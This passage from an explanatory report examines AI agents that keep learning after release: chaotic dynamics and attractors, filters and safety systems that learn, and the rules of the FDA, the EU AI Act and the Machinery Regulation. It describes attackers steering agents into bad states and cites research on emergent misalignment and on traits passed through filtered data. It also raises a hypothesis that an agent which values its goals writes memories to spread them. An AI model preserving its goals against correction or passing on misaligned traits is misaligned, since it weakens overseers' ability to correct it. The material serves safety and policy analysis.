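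Under this rule, a small gap roughly doubles with each session on average. If the evaluator measures x to within 0.001 and can tolerate an error of 0.1, the forecast is useful for about 6.6 sessions (log₂(0.1/0.001)). Measuring x a thousand times more precisely would add only about ten sessions. It would also take a million times as many tests, because the statistical error of a measured share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests.

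Other learning rules reduce differences between learners. If two cleaning robots receive the same measurements and use the averaging rule with a step size of 0.05, the gap between their estimates shrinks by 5% at each step. Pacchiardi and colleagues call such rules contractive and recommend them because their long-term behaviour is easier to predict.

They consider chaotic behaviour plausible in language agents but do not demonstrate it. The differences between Schreiber and Goldstein's training runs show that chance can affect the outcome, but not that small differences keep growing.

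### More than one end state

The other obstacle is that an agent may settle into one of several stable patterns, depending on where it starts. Mathematicians call such a pattern an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it form its basin.

Suppose a customer service agent retrieves three past cases at random and does what it did in most of them. If it granted a refund in a share x of the stored cases, the chance that at least two of the three were refunds is

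3x² − 2x³

Suppose the agent handles requests this way in large batches, and the new cases replace its memory after each batch. If it starts with refunds in 45% of cases, the share falls to 42.5% after one batch and 1.7% after seven. If it starts at 55%, the share rises to 57.5% and then to 98.3%. The agent ends up granting almost no refunds if it starts below 50% and almost all of them if it starts above 50%.

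Small measurement errors hardly matter here, except near the dividing line. Agents that start at 30% and 31% both end near zero, so their long-term behaviour is easy to predict. The danger is that sandbox tests may never start an agent on the other side of the line. If one user in 1,000 has a history that leads to the bad end state, 100 sandbox runs have about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of missing it. Among a million users, about 1,000 agents would still end up in that state.

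An attacker can search for a history that leads the agent into a bad state, and the agent may stay in that state long after the attack. Evaluators can show that a bad end state exists by finding one path to it, but they would have to know about every possible starting point to show that none exists.

Evidence from real models is limited. Zhang and colleagues varied the training schedule on one narrow task to try to steer the model towards a better-aligned end state. They found no runs that were clearly better aligned and learned the task equally well. This suggests there may have been no easily reachable alternative in their setting, but it doesn't rule one out.

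Besides contractive rules, Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend limiting how much experience an agent accumulates beyond the range of reliable forecasts, and pausing or reversing its learning when a monitor can no longer track the agent. They acknowledge that an agent without either obstacle may be impossible to build, and argue that only experiments on current agents can show whether it is possible.

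### Are output filters enough?

A developer might use a fixed filter to block harmful outputs while the agent keeps learning. As with a shield, tests of the filter remain valid when the agent changes, as long as the outputs being filtered stay similar. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that filters will still be useful for clearly harmful outputs, such as toxic language, but argue that a learning agent may develop new abilities and tendencies that a filter misses or catches too late.

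How well an output filter works depends on the harm. A filter can recognise a racial slur from the text alone. But a message approving a refund looks the same whether or not the customer deserves it, so the filter would need the order history and the company's policy as well. A fixed limit on how much the agent can refund without approval would contain the damage whatever the agent had learned, without the need to judge each message.

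### Safety measures that learn too

The safety system around an agent can also learn. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) froze the model that performs the tasks and let the safety system change. After every task, the system updated a written set of safety rules, memories, procedures and permissions. A separate guard model, which judged whether actions were safe, received further training after the first 512 tasks. Its reward penalised approving a dangerous action more than blocking a safe one.

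The researchers ran the agent through 1,024 tasks from two safety benchmarks, and many of the tasks contained attacks. SHE, an earlier system, also updates its written safety rules.

| Safety system | Tasks with an unsafe outcome | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| Fixed guard | 28.1% | 26.8% |
| SHE | 24.1% | 63.9% |
| SafeCoEvo, no updates | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| SafeCoEvo, written rules updated | 18.0% | 75.2% |
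| SafeCoEvo, rules and guard updated | 14.0% | 76.1% |

Learning made the agent more useful as well as safer, so the safety gain did not come merely from refusing more. Most of the improvement came from the written rules, which people can read and correct. Cheng and colleagues then froze the safety system and tested it on 300 new tasks. Unsafe outcomes occurred in 7.67% of them, compared with 29.19% for SHE. Training the guard further did not change the 7.67% rate, but training it on all 1,024 tasks reduced the rate to 5.67%.

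The experiment is good evidence that a safety system can learn from experience. But after every task, the system received feedback from the benchmark on whether the outcome had been safe. A company often gets this information late or not at all, and an attacker might supply false feedback. Developers also have to test a learning guard again after every update, so it loses the main advantage of a fixed one. They could limit this work by updating the guard in stages, as with the robot arms.

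### Corrections and values that spread

Continual learning could also make agents safer by letting developers correct mistakes sooner. If an agent misunderstands a customer's privacy request, a correction saved in shared memory could reach every copy that day and prevent them from repeating the mistake. With a frozen agent that has no memory, the developer would have to change its instructions or wait for the next version.

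However, a correction needs its own tests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study in which three methods for reducing misalignment lowered its rate, but particular triggers, including harmless prompts, still produced some. A tester who repeated only the original questions could miss this remaining misalignment.

Shared memory would spread mistakes as quickly as corrections. If the customer service agent that learned to please people with refunds had shared its memory with 10,000 copies, they could all have retrieved the same misleading case.

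Some researchers worry that goals and values could also spread through memories. An agent that values preserving its current goals would have a reason to write memories that pass them on, so such values might spread more readily than others. This is a hypothesis. Shao and colleagues showed that memories can change an agent's decisions, but they did not test whether values pass between agents.

The closest evidence comes from experiments on training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers misaligned a model by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with negative associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Filtering shared data for harmful content could therefore miss traits that the data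 passes on.

That experiment changed the second model's weights, whereas an agent that reads a shared note keeps its weights fixed. The tests with eight harmful examples suggest that the note's format would matter, since the examples had almost no effect when presented as documents. A shared memory that presents its entries as documents might therefore spread bad habits less than one that presents them as answers to imitate, though researchers would have to test this with agents that share a memory.

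## Rules for approving machines that change after approval

Regulators usually approve a product in the form its manufacturer submits. If the manufacturer later changes it in a way that could affect safety, the new version often needs its own approval. This works for a machine that changes once a year, but a warehouse robot that retrains its grasping policy every night could need 365 approvals a year. American and European lawmakers have therefore made it possible to approve some changes in advance. In this section, a sample is one attempted grasp by such a robot unless stated otherwise.

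### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that monitors patients. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts, which the August 2025 edition keeps:

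- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device should reach.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the tests control the risks.

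The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be breaking the law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

### One update to a patient monitor

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, an intensive care program reads signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The example uses letters in place of numbers, so the figures below are invented.

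1. The description of modifications lists one change, retraining on new patient data to reduce false alarms. The original program detects 90% of unstable episodes, and the plan allows a loss of at most two percentage points.
2. The impact assessment identifies the main risk, which is that a quieter monitor will miss more emergencies. The protocol controls this risk with a test of the detection rate.
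3. After authorisation, the manufacturer collects new data and keeps the test cases away from the developers, so that they cannot tune the model to them.
4. The retrained program gives a third fewer false alarms and detects 89.5% of 2,000 test episodes. The 95% confidence interval reaches down to 88.2%, just above the limit of 88%, so the program passes.
5. The manufacturer records the change, updates the label, informs users and releases the new version without asking the FDA again.

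With only 500 test episodes, the same detection rate would fail the test, because the lower bound of the interval would be 86.8%. The manufacturer would then have to record the failure and keep the old version.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. This guards against slow declines that Cursor's regression tests could miss.

In another of the FDA's scenarios, retraining doesn't change the rate of detection or false alarms, but the manufacturer notices that the program can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation to add this use, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. This safeguard depends on someone noticing the new ability. If retraining introduced a weakness that the planned tests don't measure, the plan would not prompt a review.

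### Planned releases or continuous learning

The FDA guidance also covers devices whose software updates the model automatically, so the agency could in principle authorise a monitor that learns without a person reviewing each update. But the FDA promises only to consider plans for such updates. It recommends manufacturers discuss these plans with the agency first, and suggests they set boundaries on what the automatic updates can change.

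Other recommendations make continuous learning difficult. A plan should contain a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different hospitals. Users also need to know how the current version performs. A manufacturer that retrains its monitor twice a year can do all this, but a monitor that learned from every patient would need an automatic way to do it, including a reliable source of correct diagnoses for the test cases. In practice, the guidance mainly suits planned releases, like the staged updates for robot arms.

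A plan can also allow different changes at different hospitals if it describes the local conditions that justify them. The same amount of testing then provides less evidence about each version. Testing ten local versions as thoroughly as the single version above would take 20,000 episodes.

### What the EU AI Act requires of systems that keep learning

Under Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so the definition can include both models that keep learning after release and frozen ones. Most of the Act's safety requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring and some safety components of regulated products.

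Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs (feedback loops). The article sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. Suppose nurses mostly record instability when a patient monitor sounds its alarm. Emergencies that the monitor misses may then enter the training data as healthy periods, and the next version will miss more of them. A provider could break this loop by having doctors review a random sample of periods without alarms.

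Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical means that will keep the system compliant.

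It is unclear how precise the description has to be. A provider cannot list the weights a network will have after a year of learning, but it can describe the learning rule, the data, the limits on behaviour and the minimum performance. Article 43(4) refers to changes in the system "and its performance", which suggests a description of the training method alone would not be enough.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, left these three provisions unchanged but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Omnibus sets no new date for Article 43, but the article will have little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

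Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt from the requirements unless their design later changes significantly. This rule is hard to apply to a system that retrains every night, because its design could change a great deal over a year without any single update being significant.

The European Union also made "AI systems that learn from their environment" a separate category in its list of what independent bodies can be qualified to assess. A body will need to be designated for this category before it can assess such systems under the Act.

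### Self-evolving safety components in machines

The Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) covers industrial robots and applies from 20 January 2027, as the Northern Ireland Assembly notes. Part A of its Annex I lists products that need an independent assessment. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* explains that the list includes safety components and embedded systems with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The annex includes these systems only if they ensure safety functions. A learned program that stops an arm when a person approaches would therefore need independent assessment, while one that only decides how to grip a box normally would not.

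Annex III of the regulation limits what such learning may do. A self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The risk assessment must also cover hazards the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.

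These rules permit learning within fixed limits, but the form of assessment affects how practical this is for a safety component. In a type examination, an independent body checks a representative design, and the manufacturer needs further approval for changes that could affect the design's conformity. Getting this approval for nightly updates would be impractical. Under full quality assurance, the body instead approves and monitors the manufacturer's system for designing and testing products. This is closer to approving a process, but the manufacturer would still have to show that this system can control nightly updates.

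The Omnibus also moved machinery to the part of the EU AI Act's Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, lawmakers wanted to avoid overlaps between the Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. That regulation is now the primary framework for AI that performs safety functions in machines, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

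The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring and incident reporting. Until standards for AI in machinery are available, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must carry out risk assessments in the meantime, using current technical standards and scientific knowledge.

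The European Union did not include Article 43(4) in the list of provisions that the new machinery requirements must reflect. The Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. This definition may produce a similar result, but it doesn't specify how a manufacturer should document a learning process in advance.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the move because AI increasingly does what mechanical safeguards or human judgement once did, and its failure can kill workers. The move does not necessarily weaken safety, because the law requires the Commission to ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. But workers' protection now depends partly on requirements that may arrive more than a year after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

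### Learning in flight

Aviation regulators are more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models that finish learning before approval and stay frozen in use. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety treats static "learned" AI and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, as separate problems. Neither document gives manufacturers an established way to certify systems that learn in flight, and certification gaps that NASA identified in 2008 help explain why.

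The European Union's Omnibus now requires the Commission to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Those requirements include controlling feedback loops, but the Omnibus neither permits nor forbids learning in flight.

It can be hard to decide whether a system is still learning in operation. Neural-Fly's network is frozen, but the controller adjusts its coefficients many times a second. A regulator could treat this as ordinary adaptive control with fixed software or as learning in operation, and the second view would make certification much harder.

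Suppose the warehouse company also operates a certified cargo drone that retrains overnight and flies with frozen weights each day. Each new network would be a change to an approved design. Under EU aviation rules, changes with an appreciable effect on airworthiness generally need EASA's approval. An approved design organisation can approve minor changes itself, using procedures that EASA has already checked. A nightly change to the flight controller would be hard to present as minor.

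### A grasping policy that changes every night

The warehouse robot lifts boxes of up to 10 kg and retrains its grasping policy each night on the day's samples. A separate controller, which does not learn, limits the arm's speed and force and stops it when someone comes near.

The table shows which changes need a new assessment. The first two columns of answers are analogies, because the FDA does not regulate warehouse robots and Article 43(4) no longer applies directly to machinery.

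| Change | FDA-style plan | AI Act, Article 43(4) | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly retraining on the usual boxes, with all tests passed | No, if the plan covers it | No, if the provider fixed and documented it in advance | Probably not, if the fixed controller performs all the safety functions |
| Release of a version that failed its test | Very likely | Yes, if it affects compliance | Unclear if the added risk is small |
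| Boxes of 25 kg | Yes, unless the plan covers them | Yes, if unplanned and outside the assessed purpose | Yes, if unplanned and the extra risk requires new protective measures |
| The controller that detects people also starts to learn | Yes, unless the plan covers it | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance | Yes, by an independent body |

Keeping the safety functions in a fixed controller therefore saves the manufacturer a good deal of regulatory work.

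But the grasping policy may still affect safety. If the robot learns to hold boxes by one corner to save time, it could drop one on a worker's foot while staying within every speed and force limit. The European Union explains in a recital to the Omnibus that a system fulfils a safety function when its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks. Systems used only to optimise performance do not normally count as safety components. But the amended AI Act makes an exception for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, which might include a grasping policy that can cause a robot to drop heavy boxes near people.

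A system can therefore meet the AI Act's definition of a safety component without ensuring a safety function under the Machinery Regulation. For AI in products, high-risk status also generally depends on whether the product needs an independent assessment. The manufacturer could conclude that the robot doesn't need one, and a court or regulator might later disagree.

Another difficulty is that the Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving." If the controller that detects people retrained overnight but kept its weights fixed during each shift, a manufacturer could argue that it was releasing ordinary software updates. The stronger reading is that the machine evolves through its own experience whether its weights change overnight or during a shift. Otherwise, a manufacturer could avoid the independent assessment by delaying each update by a few hours.

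### Do the rules assume a finished product?

Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that much AI regulation treats a model as a finished product with fixed abilities. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, which is used as a proxy for capability. That proxy becomes less reliable if a model gains abilities from its users after release. Audits before release have the same weakness, because a model could be tested and found unable to help with biological weapons, then gain that ability from its work in a university laboratory.

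An opinion piece in Mint describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a one-billion-parameter model initially solved none of the puzzles in a test set, but solved over 70% after learning from training notes it had generated itself. Such a large improvement in a small model supports the objection to using size as the only test, although the task was narrow and the result does not show that the model became dangerous or generally capable.

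Learning after release also makes it harder to assign liability. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate, another company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent's use gradually makes it discriminate again. The insurance agent caused the change but may be the person least able to detect it. Learning after release also weakens rules aimed at AI companies, because the important changes may happen after the model has left their control.

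The Mint article proposes that the developer's responsibility end once it has built guardrails that can survive further learning. The organisation using the model would then be strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions it took. The article compares this to electricity, where the supplier's liability ends at the customer's meter. But the developer of a learning model designs the rule by which it changes, whereas an electricity supplier does not design the customer's wiring. Strict liability would encourage users to be careful, but a warehouse manager, for example, would still not know how to find a fault in the learning rule.

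### Approving a bounded process

A regulator can answer the fixed-product objection by approving the process that produces each version, as the FDA already does for planned changes. Wilf-Townsend also suggests that regulators might control how developers allow their models to change. This works only if the process rejects bad versions often enough and its mistakes have limited consequences.

Suppose the warehouse company tests each night's policy on 300 new samples and releases it only if the robot drops nothing. As with the robot arms, the test takes about 100 minutes, so it can run overnight. A policy that drops 1% of boxes has a 4.9% chance of passing (0.99³⁰⁰). If one night in ten produces such a policy, the company will create about 36 a year and release almost two of them. The regulator can therefore estimate how often the process releases a substandard policy, but can't assume that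 every released version meets the standard.

The test also sometimes rejects good policies. A policy that drops only 0.1% of boxes will fail on about 26% of nights, and the robot will then keep its previous policy. If the company repeats the test until a good policy passes, it will also give bad policies more chances to pass. An approved process therefore has to specify the number of attempts as well as the pass mark.

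A few undetected bad policies may be acceptable if a dropped box lands in an empty, fenced area, but not if the arm works above people, because 300 samples cannot establish a very low injury rate. The company would then need a stronger fixed guard or a mathematical certificate, though such certificates so far exist only for small problems.

The warehouse company can test one policy each night and send it to all its robots. Process approval is harder when every customer's agent learns separately, even if evaluators test the agents' trajectories in a sandbox first. A regulator could reasonably approve shared, staged updates but not allow each robot to learn independently.

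The approval also needs to state when learning must stop. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will monitor devices after an update and whether they have criteria for restoring an earlier version. For the warehouse robot, a regulator could require, for example, that if the fixed controller intervenes twice as often after an update, the robot returns to its previous policy and stops learning until engineers have found the cause.
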